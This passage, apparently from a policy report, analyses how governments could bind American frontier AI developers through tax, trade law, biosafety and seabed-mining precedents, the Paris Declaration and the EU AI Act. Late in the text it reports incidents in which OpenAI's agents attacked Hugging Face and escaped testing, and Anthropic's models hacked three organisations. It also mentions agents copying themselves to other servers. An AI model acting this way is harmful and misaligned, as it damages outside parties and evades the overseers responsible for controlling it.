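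The third rule is the backstop. Suppose an American group earns $1 billion at home and research credits reduce its tax there to 12%. If we ignore an allowance for wages and equipment, the group owes another $30 million to reach the minimum. Countries that apply the backstop divide that sum, half by the group's employees in each country and half by its tangible assets there. If only Germany and South Korea applied the rule, they would collect the full $30 million between them.

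The minimum tax works well against a holdout. A multinational group owes the same amount when a country stays out, as long as the group has a taxable subsidiary in a participating country. A home state that refuses the tax only gives up revenue to the countries that apply it. Unlike a trade ban, the rule doesn't need a critical number of participants to work, and the countries applying it gain revenue instead of losing trade.

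The backstop also lets foreign governments tax profits an American company earned in the United States, which members of Congress regarded as an intrusion. The participating countries had agreed to leave such profits alone until 2026 if the home state's corporate tax rate was at least 20%. The American federal rate is 21%, so no country could yet apply the backstop to those profits when the dispute reached its critical point.

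### The "revenge tax" and the exemption

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump declared in a memorandum that the agreement had no force in the United States and told the Treasury to propose protective measures. On 22 May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill by 215 votes to 214. Its section 899, soon known as the "revenge tax", would have raised American taxes on income earned in the United States by people, companies and governments from offending countries, including any that had the backstop or a digital services tax. Rates would have risen by five percentage points a year, up to 20 points above the normal rate.

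The measure would have hurt Americans too. Congress's tax staff estimated that the House version would raise $116 billion over ten years, but investors feared it would drive foreign capital out of the country, and foreign companies with American factories warned about jobs. The Senate's version, released on 16 June, lowered the maximum increase to 15 percentage points and set a later start date. Even so, the threat was believable because the House had already passed its version and the penalty would have applied almost automatically to countries that had the tax. The loss of fishing rights had worked in much the same way against whaling countries.

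The other G7 members gave way within weeks. Treasury Secretary Bessent announced an understanding with them on 26 June and asked Congress to drop section 899. The G7's statement of 28 June accepted a "side-by-side" system that would exempt groups with American parent companies from the second and third rules, on both domestic and foreign profits. The statement explicitly linked this system to the removal of section 899, and the bill became law on 4 July without the section.

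The exemption still needed the agreement of the wider 147-member negotiating group. The members published the terms on 5 January 2026, to apply to financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026. In principle, any home state can qualify if it has a corporate tax rate of at least 20%, a domestic minimum tax of 15% and a broad tax on its companies' foreign income, but at first the United States was the only country listed. The members promised to review the arrangement by 2029.

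The first rule survived, so Ireland can still raise its tax on an American subsidiary's Irish profits to 15%, and the United States has to credit such taxes on the same terms as other foreign taxes. But if a subsidiary books its profit in a tax haven that doesn't use the first rule, no third country can collect the difference between the tax paid there and 15%. Only the American tax on foreign profits applies, and it has a somewhat lower rate and is averaged across countries.

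Retaliation explains this result much better than it explains the shipping vote, because the threat appears in the G7 statement itself as part of the bargain. Other factors made it easier for the G7 governments to give way. The 2021 agreement already included a promise to consider how the existing American tax on foreign profits could coexist with the new rules, although that promise did not extend to exempting what American companies earn at home. An American business group had also challenged the backstop in Belgium's Constitutional Court. And the G7 governments were negotiating over Trump's tariffs at the time, so section 899 was not the only penalty they had to consider.

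The part that survived taxes profits where companies earn them, while the part that was dropped extended to profits earned in the United States. A rule for AI services sold in Europe resembles the surviving part, and a European charge on models trained and used only in America would resemble the dropped one. Many governments had also enacted the local tax before the dispute and were collecting money from it, whereas the shipping framework had no revenue and no certain start date.

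### What trade law permits

A coalition that restricted trade with a non-party would have to justify the restrictions under the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) generally forbids import bans and unequal treatment of members. Its Article XX allows exceptions for measures that serve a listed aim, such as protecting health, public morals or exhaustible natural resources. These measures must also not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or serve as disguised protectionism.

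The main precedent for restricting imports because of how another country produces them concerns shrimp nets, which can drown sea turtles. A 1989 American law barred shrimp from countries that didn't require their fishing boats to protect turtles much as American boats did. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO. Its Appellate Body, which heard appeals from its dispute panels, ruled in October 1998 that such a law could in principle qualify under Article XX. It found that the turtles had a sufficient connection to the United States because they migrate through American waters.

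The United States still lost, because of how it had applied the law. It had demanded essentially the same programme everywhere, whatever the local conditions. It had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but had not seriously negotiated with the four complainants. It had given some Caribbean countries three years to adapt, but Asian countries only about four months. It even refused shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if they came from a country it had not approved.

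The United States then revised its guidelines to accept programmes of comparable effectiveness and opened talks with the Asian countries. Malaysia challenged the ban again and lost in 2001. The Appellate Body held that the United States had to negotiate in good faith but did not have to reach an agreement before restricting imports. A country therefore can't make trade measures against it unlawful simply by refusing to sign an agreement.

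An AI coalition could take the same approach by offering Washington serious talks, accepting American safety testing that achieved comparable results, applying the same rules to Chinese developers, and admitting a compliant company even if its government stayed out. Harm from an AI system inside the importing country would have a clearer connection to that country than the migrating turtles had to the United States in the WTO shrimp case. But most access to AI models is a service, and services fall under a separate WTO agreement with a similar but shorter list of exceptions. That list covers public order and health but not natural resources, and no Appellate Body ruling has applied it to AI safety.

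Governments can also invoke national security. The United States argues that each country decides for itself when its security is at stake, but a WTO panel rejected that argument in 2022 when it ruled against American steel tariffs. The United States appealed, and the case has not proceeded since.

The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members until too few remained. A government that loses before a panel can now appeal "into the void", which prevents the ruling from becoming binding. The EU, China, Japan and others have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined.

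Because the WTO's Appellate Body cannot hear appeals, either side can block a panel ruling by appealing against it. If Washington punished a country for joining an AI treaty, that country could win before a panel and still not get the authorisation that WTO members are supposed to have before they retaliate. The EU could likewise block a ruling against its AI rules if the United States won a case. A 2021 regulation also lets the EU impose counter-measures when an opponent blocks a case in this way. A small country gains less from being able to retaliate. Antigua and Barbuda won a WTO dispute over American restrictions on online gambling and in 2007 received permission to retaliate by $21 million a year, a sum too small to worry the United States.

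American law may be a stronger restraint on US retaliation. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise them. But other laws still allow tariffs after an investigation, and visa restrictions and port fees do not depend on the emergency-powers law.

### Threats over digital and AI rules

Washington has already threatened penalties over the kind of rule that an AI coalition would use:

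- On 21 February 2025, Trump signed a memorandum providing for tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations that target American companies.
- On 27 June 2025, he broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax. Canada announced two days later that it would withdraw the tax.
- On 25 August 2025, he threatened countries that have digital taxes or rules for online services and markets with new tariffs and with restrictions on exports of American chips.
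- On 16 December 2025, the US Trade Representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies if the EU kept enforcing its digital rules against American ones.
- On 23 December 2025, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed its law on online platforms.

These threats mostly concerned taxes, competition and online speech, but two also involved AI. The August threat would deny chips to countries that need them to build their own AI, and Mistral was among the possible targets named in the December one. The American mission in Brussels had lobbied in April 2025 against a code of practice for developers under the EU AI Act, which the European Commission can now enforce against the most capable models.

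## Companies whose government refused the treaty: genetically modified crops and seabed mining

Washington can threaten governments that regulate companies operating under American law, but those companies still have to decide whether to follow foreign rules. American grain traders follow importers' rules on genetically modified crops because they want the sales, even though the United States never joined the main treaty on that trade. The United States also never joined the treaty that governs deep-seabed mining, and The Metals Company is using American law to get around the international regulator. The Metals Company is Canadian, and Syngenta, the company at the centre of the crop case, is Swiss, but both turned to the United States for permission that others had not yet given.

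### The Cartagena Protocol

Governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety in January 2000, and it took effect in September 2003. It covers trade in living modified organisms, such as seeds and whole grain, but not processed goods such as maize oil. Only parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity can join the protocol. The United States signed that convention in 1993, but the Senate never approved it. American negotiators still influenced the protocol through the Miami Group, six exporting countries that wanted light rules for grain.

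Most modified crops are grown in countries outside the protocol. According to ISAAA, an organisation that promotes agricultural biotechnology, American farmers planted 37.5% of the world's area of modified crops in 2019. Argentina and Canada, which signed the protocol but never ratified it, bring the share grown outside it to about 57%. But the protocol covers most of the big importers, including China, the European Union, Japan and Mexico.

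Its strictest rules apply to organisms that will be released into the environment, mainly seed for planting. They require advance consent for the first shipment:

1. The exporter notifies the importing country in writing.
2. The importing country acknowledges the notice within 90 days.
3. It bases its decision on a risk assessment, which it can make the exporter carry out or pay for.
4. Within 270 days of the notice it approves the import, refuses it, asks for more information or extends the deadline. Silence does not count as consent, and a country may refuse even if the science is uncertain.

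The Miami Group, a bloc of crop exporters that included the United States, kept bulk shipments of modified grain for food, feed and processing out of the Cartagena Protocol's advance informed agreement procedure. Instead, a party that approves a modified crop for these uses at home must tell the other parties within 15 days, and each importing country then decides under its own law whether to accept it. Shipping papers must state that the cargo "may contain" modified organisms and is not meant for planting.

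Article 24 requires trade with non-parties to be consistent with the protocol's objective and lets parties make separate arrangements with them. This is far weaker than the ozone treaty's trade ban. In October 2003 the United States and Canada agreed with Mexico, a party, on how to label grain. A cargo sold as unmodified needed no "may contain" statement if at least 95% of it was unmodified. Most American exporters only had to add a line to their invoices because of the protocol.

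### China's rejection of Viptera maize

Importers' own laws were far more demanding. Viptera is a maize that Syngenta modified to kill caterpillars. The US Department of Agriculture cleared it in April 2010, and farmers first grew it commercially in 2011. Syngenta had applied for import approval in China but started selling the seed before it got an answer. Under the biotechnology industry's guidelines, companies were supposed to get approval in key export markets, at a minimum Canada and Japan, before selling a new seed. Syngenta had approval in both countries. China had bought little American maize until then, but in 2012 it bought about five million tonnes.

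In 2011 the grain trader Bunge announced that it would not accept Viptera, because China had not approved it. Syngenta sued, and a federal judge in Iowa declined to make Bunge take the grain. In 2012 Syngenta's chief executive told investors that Chinese approval was probably only days away.

In November 2013 Chinese inspectors found the Viptera trait in an American cargo and turned the shipment back. By the following April they had blocked 1.45 million tonnes, according to the National Grain and Feed Association, which represents American grain companies. Viptera made up only about 3% of American maize, but grain elevators mix the harvests of many farms and China tolerated no trace of an unapproved trait, so one company's seed endangered almost everyone's exports to China. If 3% of farms grow Viptera and a cargo combines grain from 100 farms picked at random, the chance that the cargo contains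 none is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%.

The association put the industry's losses at up to $2.9 billion, though its members stood to gain from a high figure. Cargill, a large trader, sued Syngenta for more than $90 million, and many thousands of farmers sued over lower maize prices. Syngenta said it had sold a legal product and that a record harvest had pushed prices down. In June 2017 a federal jury in Kansas found the company negligent and awarded farmers in that state $217.7 million. Syngenta then agreed to pay $1.51 billion to settle claims from farmers, grain handlers and ethanol plants across the country, without admitting fault. A judge approved the settlement in December 2018 and gave about a third of it to the lawyers.

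China approved Viptera in December 2014. The losses therefore came from selling the seed before that approval, not from any safety problem inspectors found. China also held huge stocks of domestic maize that the state had bought at high prices, so keeping American grain out was convenient. A company that needs a foreign government's approval has to rely on that government to act in good faith.

American traders and courts gave China's rule force inside the United States, and no American official had to agree with it. Bunge refused the grain to protect its own sales, and a Kansas jury made Syngenta pay for ignoring the risk that China would reject it. Foreign buyers can also stop a product before it reaches the market. In 2004 Monsanto, an American company, shelved a herbicide-resistant wheat after customers in Japan and Europe warned that they might stop buying American wheat altogether.

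### How much of this the protocol caused

The protocol probably had almost no effect on the Viptera case. Its consent procedure doesn't apply to grain for animal feed, and China adopted its own approval rules in 2001, four years before joining the protocol. The European Union has required approval for modified crops since 1990, and its regulators stopped approving new ones in the late 1990s, before the protocol existed. American officials said this was costing their farmers about $300 million a year in maize sales. American exporters would have faced much the same obstacles in both markets without the protocol.

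The protocol did more for countries with few regulators of their own. A developing country without a biosafety law can declare that it will decide on first imports of a modified grain after a risk assessment, and it can check the protocol's database to see what other governments have approved. Many poorer countries also wrote their biosafety laws with international help after joining. However, these rules only mattered to exporters who cared about selling to those countries, and most of the money was in markets that already had laws.

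The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the European rules at the World Trade Organization. In *EC–Biotech* (2006), a panel ruled that a general halt in approvals between June 1999 and August 2003 had caused undue delay, and that bans by six member states lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether modified crops were safe, or whether the EU could require approval before sale.

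The EU had asked the panel to take the protocol into account when interpreting trade law. Under the Vienna Convention, interpreters must consider other rules of international law "applicable in the relations between the parties". The panel read "the parties" as all members of the World Trade Organization, many of which had not joined the protocol. The United States had ratified neither the protocol nor its parent convention. The panel therefore had no duty to consider the protocol, although it could have used it as evidence of what words mean, as it would use a dictionary.

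A study group of the UN's International Law Commission criticised this reading in the same year. Hardly any treaty has the same members as the World Trade Organization, so the panel's test would shut almost all other treaties out of trade disputes. The criticism is persuasive, but the panel also had a narrower reason that is harder to answer, which is that using the protocol against the United States would have come close to imposing it on a state that had refused it. A coalition that restricted American AI under a treaty would face the same difficulty, so it would do better to defend its measures with evidence of risk than with the treaty.

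The EU did not appeal, but it kept its approval system. Winning the case therefore gave American farmers quicker decisions at best, and they still could not sell Europeans a crop the EU had not approved.

### The International Seabed Authority

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) declares the seabed beyond national waters, and the minerals in it, the "common heritage" of humankind. The International Seabed Authority administers them and has more than 170 members, because every party to the convention belongs automatically. President Reagan rejected the convention and its mining rules in 1982. The other states revised the rules in 1994, largely to satisfy rich countries, but the US Senate has never approved the convention.

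A company that wants to search for minerals needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority and a member state to sponsor it. The Authority also reserves areas for developing countries and for a mining enterprise of its own. It has issued more than 30 exploration contracts, according to *The race to mine the seabed* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance. But it has spent some 15 years negotiating rules for commercial mining without finishing them. Tsioumanis, Davenport and Ovalle (2026), in *Summary of the Thirty-first Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority*, count 46 countries that want a moratorium or a pause until scientists know more about the deep sea.

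Most of the commercial interest is in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, 4.5 million square kilometres of Pacific seabed between Mexico and Hawaii. Potato-sized nodules there contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The Metals Company holds two exploration contracts in the zone through its subsidiaries. The island state of Nauru sponsors one subsidiary, Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI), and Tonga sponsors the other, Tonga Offshore Mining (TOML).

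### The American licence

In March 2025, just before the end of a meeting of the Authority's council, The Metals Company announced that its American subsidiary would apply to mine under US law. Its chief executive, Gerard Barron, wanted a regulator that would give the application a fair hearing. On 24 April President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to speed up seabed mining licences, including for international waters.

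The United States licenses seabed mining under the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which Congress meant as a stopgap until the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea was ready. The act claims no territory but regulates what American citizens and companies do on the seabed, including the US subsidiaries of foreign companies. NOAA, the US oceans agency, grants exploration licences and permits for commercial recovery. In January 2026 it began to let companies apply for both at once, with a single environmental impact statement. The Metals Company's annual filing says that neither the act nor the current rules impose royalties on the minerals. The International Seabed Authority would require payments and share the proceeds among states.

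NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026), an August notice, found that the application contained all the required information and scheduled a public hearing for 13 October. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported that NOAA expected to decide by mid-December. NOAA had announced no decision by 5 December. It has never approved commercial mining of the deep seabed, and nobody has yet mined it commercially.

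Domestic law may still slow the company. On 30 September the Center for Biological Diversity and another conservation group sued NOAA for certifying an exploration application from the company without releasing the documents behind it, according to the center's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The suit concerns American rules on public participation, so the plaintiffs can win without a ruling on who owns the seabed.

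Other companies have followed. Mongabay calculated in *US deep-sea mining claims in Pacific's high seas now rival the area* (2026) that the areas in the zone that companies have requested or obtained from the United States equal about half of what the Authority has designated for mining there. Some of these claims overlap one another, and about 80,000 square kilometres of them lie in areas the Authority has reserved. The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026) reports that no other country is known to accept such applications on its own.

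### The Authority's answer

The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, responded at once that any unilateral mining would violate international law. In July 2025 the council opened an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their obligations. RNZ's *International Seabed Authority launches inquiry into deep sea mining firm* (2025) described it as an inquiry into The Metals Company. In January 2026 Carvalho wrote to 21 contractors asking about possible breaches. All 21 reported no breaches, and two called the request unlawful.

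In May 2026 NORI and TOML asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, to suspend the inquiry. On 18 July the chamber ordered the Authority to explain to the two companies how the inquiry had come about, and ordered both sides to cooperate and not to aggravate the dispute. Each side claimed victory. Greenpeace Canada (2026) stressed that the chamber had refused to suspend the inquiry, while Nauru's government said the chamber had unanimously decided in NORI's favour (PINA, 2026). Both accounts are selective, because the inquiry can continue but the Authority first has to justify its procedure.

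Two days later, the council extended NORI's exploration contract by five years (International Seabed Authority, 2026). Several European and Latin American members insisted that the extension did not prejudge the inquiry. They had a legal reason to treat the two separately, since a commission of experts had found that NORI met the criteria for an extension. But The Metals Company now remains in the international system while its American subsidiary applies to mine outside it. According to Greenpeace, the American application uses data that the company's subsidiaries collected under contracts with the Authority, when nobody else had the right to explore the area.

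The council can suspend or end a contract for serious, persistent and wilful violations, but only after written warnings, and the company says it has received none. Ending the contracts would also remove most of the Authority's remaining power over the company. TOML's contract expires in January 2027, so the Authority may soon face the same choice again.

The members could not agree even to ask the chamber for an advisory opinion on mining outside the convention. *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026) suggests a narrower legal question than who owns the nodules, arguing that customary law requires the United States to prevent pollution and to assess environmental impact beforehand, whatever it thinks of the Authority. This argument is more promising than the one about ownership, because the United States has openly rejected the international mining rules since the early 1980s but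 accepts much of the rest of the convention as custom. A favourable opinion would still not stop a ship from mining.

Currie (2025), a lawyer testifying before a House subcommittee, described a different harm. The United States relies on the law of the sea when it objects to illegal fishing or defends its navy's right of passage, and it will persuade fewer countries if it ignores the parts it dislikes. That may well be true, but the harm would fall on the American government in later disputes, not on the mining company.

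### Ships and smelters in party states

Members of the convention can put pressure on the company's partners more easily than on the company itself. The company describes its business as substantially dependent on Allseas, a Swiss-based offshore contractor that is to operate the collection ship *Hidden Gem*. Another partner, PAMCO, smelted a trial batch of 2,000 tonnes of nodules at a plant in Hachinohe, Japan. Switzerland and Japan are parties to the convention, and Article 137 bars parties from recognising rights to seabed minerals acquired outside the convention's rules. A Japanese court might therefore refuse to treat the nodules as the company's property, which would worry anyone who lends against them or buys the metal.

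Allseas also has its own business to protect. Greenpeace (2026) describes its ties to Blue Minerals Jamaica, another company with an exploration contract from the Authority. Greenpeace's *Don't Mine the Deep* (2025) claimed that The Metals Company's contractors would not proceed until the legal conditions were settled. The Metals Company has since told investors that it has agreed the main commercial terms with Allseas for finishing and operating the system. Agreeing terms is a smaller commitment than sending a ship, so the real test of whether Allseas will take part will come if NOAA grants the permit. Neither Switzerland nor Japan appears to have ordered its company to stay out.

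The company is trying to reduce this exposure. It plans a processing plant in the United States, according to *TMC pushes US seafloor mining hub amid widening losses*, although it lost $319.8 million in 2025 and ended the year with $117.6 million in cash. Clifford Chance notes that the US government is also planning a $12 billion stockpile of critical minerals and discussing minimum prices with friendly countries. If those plans succeed, the company could mine, smelt and sell without relying on buyers in countries that object.

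The company has also given its two sponsors, Nauru and Tonga, a financial reason to keep sponsoring it. Each could end its subsidiary's contract by withdrawing its sponsorship, but both may receive "continuity" payments if another subsidiary mines their contract areas under American law. Nauru also has options on about 9.1 million of the company's shares, and Tonga on one million.

### Where AI resembles maize and where it resembles nodules

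Importers could influence Syngenta, Bunge and Monsanto because the industry needed their business. The International Seabed Authority has had much less influence over The Metals Company, because it offers permission to mine, which the United States may also grant. Frontier AI has features of both industries.

| | Modified maize | Seabed nodules | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for buyers in party states | high for exported grain | low if the United States buys the metal | perhaps a third to half of revenue comes from abroad |
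| Need for suppliers in party states | low | high for now: a Swiss ship operator and a Japanese smelter | high for new chips, low for those already installed |
| Cost of serving markets separately | high, because elevators mix grain | low | low for direct access, higher for software built on a model |
| Importers' or regulator's rules | in force | unfinished for commercial mining | in force in the EU; no treaty |

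Sales of AI services are most like the maize trade, because a developer that wants foreign customers has to meet their governments' conditions. But a developer can separate its markets much more easily than a grain elevator can. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals in June 2026, the company could still serve Americans. A European refusal would likewise affect only European sales, whereas China's refusal of Viptera maize threatened the exports of farmers who had never planted it.

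When other companies build products on a model, the risk is closer to that of mixed grain. A software firm that sells one accounting program in Boston and Berlin would rather not maintain two versions. If the underlying model lacked European approval, the firm could refuse to use it anywhere, as Bunge refused Viptera. American firms with large foreign sales could extend a foreign rule to the American market this way, and their contracts might let them sue a developer that had promised an approval it didn't get. How often this would happen depends on how easily firms can switch models for one market, and they can often do so by changing settings.

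Training and internal use look more like seabed mining. A developer can train a model in Texas on chips it already owns, use it for its own research and sell it to the US government without asking any foreign regulator. It is better placed than The Metals Company, which still needs to borrow a foreign ship and find a buyer for its metal. The developer does depend on other countries for new chips, but their governments have shown no more wish to restrict the supply than Switzerland has to hold back Allseas.

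The seabed case also shows how companies from member countries can get around a treaty. The Metals Company, which is Canadian, reached the American regulator by setting up an American subsidiary, and a French or Korean AI developer that disliked a treaty's limits could do the same. It would be more tempted if the treaty required permission for large training runs before members had agreed on how to grant it. Because the Authority had not finished its mining rules, The Metals Company had a respectable reason to leave, and the members that wanted to stop it had little to offer in return for staying.

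## Applying rules directly to American AI companies

Governments that can't get the United States to accept limits on frontier AI can still deal directly with American developers. They can ask for promises, as nine governments did in Paris in November 2026, or attach obligations to sales, as the European Union does through its AI Act. The leading developers have a reason to cooperate because they want foreign customers. They have much less reason to do so for models they build for their own use and never sell abroad.

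### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting of leaders and AI executives, many of whom joined by video. His office, the Élysée, published the resulting text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), with the fullest list of signatories. The signatories are nine states (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia).

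Early press reports counted six states and ten companies as signatories. The list published the next day in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) omits Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but includes Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, nor did China, Google or Meta. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic were using slightly less than half of the compute of the five leading American developers at the end of 2025. By that estimate, developers that have promised nothing in Paris were using more than half.

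The text contains some firm commitments and some very loose ones.

| Subject | What the signatories promise | What limits the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | a common framework for testing models and managing risks, with a public repository | nobody has written the framework yet; signatories publish only "non-sensitive" findings |
| Disclosure | developers disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | no date or required level of detail |
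| Outside testing | developers support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators | only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Shutdown | developers build mechanisms to stop a model, including during training and internal use | only for operations within their control |
| Incidents | signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents | they will explore whether a new mechanism would help |
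| Whistleblowers | governments offer confidential channels | the US government did not sign |

The clause on outside testing is the most heavily qualified. Under wording not shown in the table, developers will support evaluation "as appropriate" and consistently with existing practices. A developer that already gives a few chosen testers access on its own terms could therefore comply without changing anything. The promise to disclose known risks has no such qualifier, but a company can keep it with a short, general document.

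The shutdown clause goes further than most American law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, notes that a California bill once required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York has such a requirement. In Paris, OpenAI and Anthropic promised a version of it that also applies to models they haven't released. But the clause doesn't specify when a developer must use the mechanism, and it lists restrictions and pauses as alternatives to a shutdown. A developer also can't shut down a model that other people have downloaded, or an agent that has copied itself to someone else's server.

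The signatories also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, but the text doesn't specify which country's authorities count. An American company could point to its own government, which relies mostly on voluntary testing. French officials could answer that the EU's standards apply to whatever the company sells in France.

### The value of promises without penalties

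According to Stanciuc, CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement. The complaint is fair, since the declaration sets no deadlines or level of risk at which a developer must stop, appoints no one to check compliance, and provides for no penalties. Signing required little of companies, so the signatures are weak evidence of how a company would behave if keeping its word hurt its business.

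The better argument for the declaration is that AI companies' promises have sometimes preceded laws. In May 2024, 20 companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included publishing a safety framework. In 2025, California and New York both enacted laws requiring large developers to publish such a framework. CSIS finds that the state bills that passed were modest and mirrored existing industry practice, while the most demanding bills failed. New York lawmakers removed mandatory outside evaluation from their bill after fierce opposition. California lawmakers also removed it from theirs, but Illinois has since approved such a requirement.

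A legislature can therefore make a promise legally binding more easily when the leading companies have already made it in public. In the meantime, employees and journalists can hold the companies to what they signed. But the state laws mostly required developers to continue what they were already doing rather than do something they had resisted. The Paris signatories could likewise write the shutdown clause into their own law, which would also bind Google and Meta if they sold models there.

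### Which companies the EU AI Act reaches

The AI Act already binds companies that have made no commitments. Under Article 2, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, it applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. This includes models offered for free. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company places a model on the market when it first offers it in the EU through a download, a cloud service, an application or an interface for other programs. A provider based outside the EU normally has to appoint a representative there before placing a model on the market.

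The Act's obligations increase with the amount of computation used to train a model. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. The provider must document how it built the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". The provider must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Open-weight models get no exemption from these further duties, so they also apply to the Chinese developers whose models Europeans download.

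Like other limits based on compute, the threshold becomes less effective over time because developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced models, but this power helps only if officials know what the model can do.

### Powers and fines since August 2026

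The duties began to apply to new models in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its enforcement arm, the AI Office, can now demand documents and evaluate a model. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, for giving misleading information, or for refusing access to a model. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that being based in the United States does not put a laboratory outside the regulator's authority.

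These powers should speed up access to models. Before August, the EU spent months asking Anthropic for access to Mythos, a model that could find software vulnerabilities on a large scale. The company agreed in June. The AI Office may still struggle to use the access it gets, since only 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe.

Lawyers disagree about how far the powers go. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who advises the Irish government on AI, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict a model from the European market and that its power ends at fines. He is right that the Commission can't switch off a model itself, but it can fine a provider that refuses such a request.

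For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. If Europe brought in 20% of its revenue, the fine would equal 15% of a year's European sales, so the company would usually do better to comply or pay than to leave the European market. But the maximum is based on the previous year's turnover, so if sales have doubled since then, it is only 1.5% of current sales. A developer might choose to pay the fine if it expected a rival to overtake it during a few months of extra testing.

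The first cases concern the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and similar incidents at Anthropic. On 31 July, two days before the Commission's powers began, Anthropic said its models had hacked three other organisations (Fortune, 2026). Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. Citing a Euronews report, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

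On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that the US administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests, as it had with the EU's other digital rules.

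### Whether the Act covers testing before release

Both incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts much research. Article 2(6) excludes models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before they go on the market.

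Some lawyers conclude that these provisions put the incidents outside the Commission's authority. Recital 25 of the Act's preamble, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, supports this reading. It extends the exemption to research aimed at making products, which seems to include testing a commercial model before release.

On the other side, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the exemption can't create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment. The exception for real-world testing gives this argument only weak support, because it fits an escape badly. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather data, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have planned a trial on Hugging Face.

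Each side can quote Recital 97. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 97*, the duties begin once a model is on the market and do not apply to purely internal processes that affect nobody outside the company. But it also says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject" to the relevant obligations. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding.

In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, treats the question as open but tries to reconcile the provisions by dividing a model's life into stages. Research and testing before a company starts using a model internally would fall outside the Act. The Act would apply once staff used the model for their work, unless the company had developed it solely for scientific research. This reading would bring much internal use under the Act, but it might still exclude the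 July escape, because OpenAI was testing the models at the time.

The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty. He thought lawmakers would have to update the Act if the exemption proved that broad.

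The Commission's most promising argument is that a provider has to manage the systemic risks of a model it sells over the model's whole life, including its development. If OpenAI later sold one of the escaped models in Europe, the Commission could ask how the company had contained it during testing and fine it for negligence. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. The Court of Justice of the EU would make the final ruling, probably years after the incidents. Other governments that want to copy the Act would find it simpler to write a law that expressly covers internal use, as California has done.

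### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose an American company trains a model in Texas, uses it only in its American offices to design better AI, and never offers it to anyone else. The company hasn't placed the model on the European market. The Act also covers AI systems that a provider puts into service "for own use in the Union", but this company uses its model in the United States.

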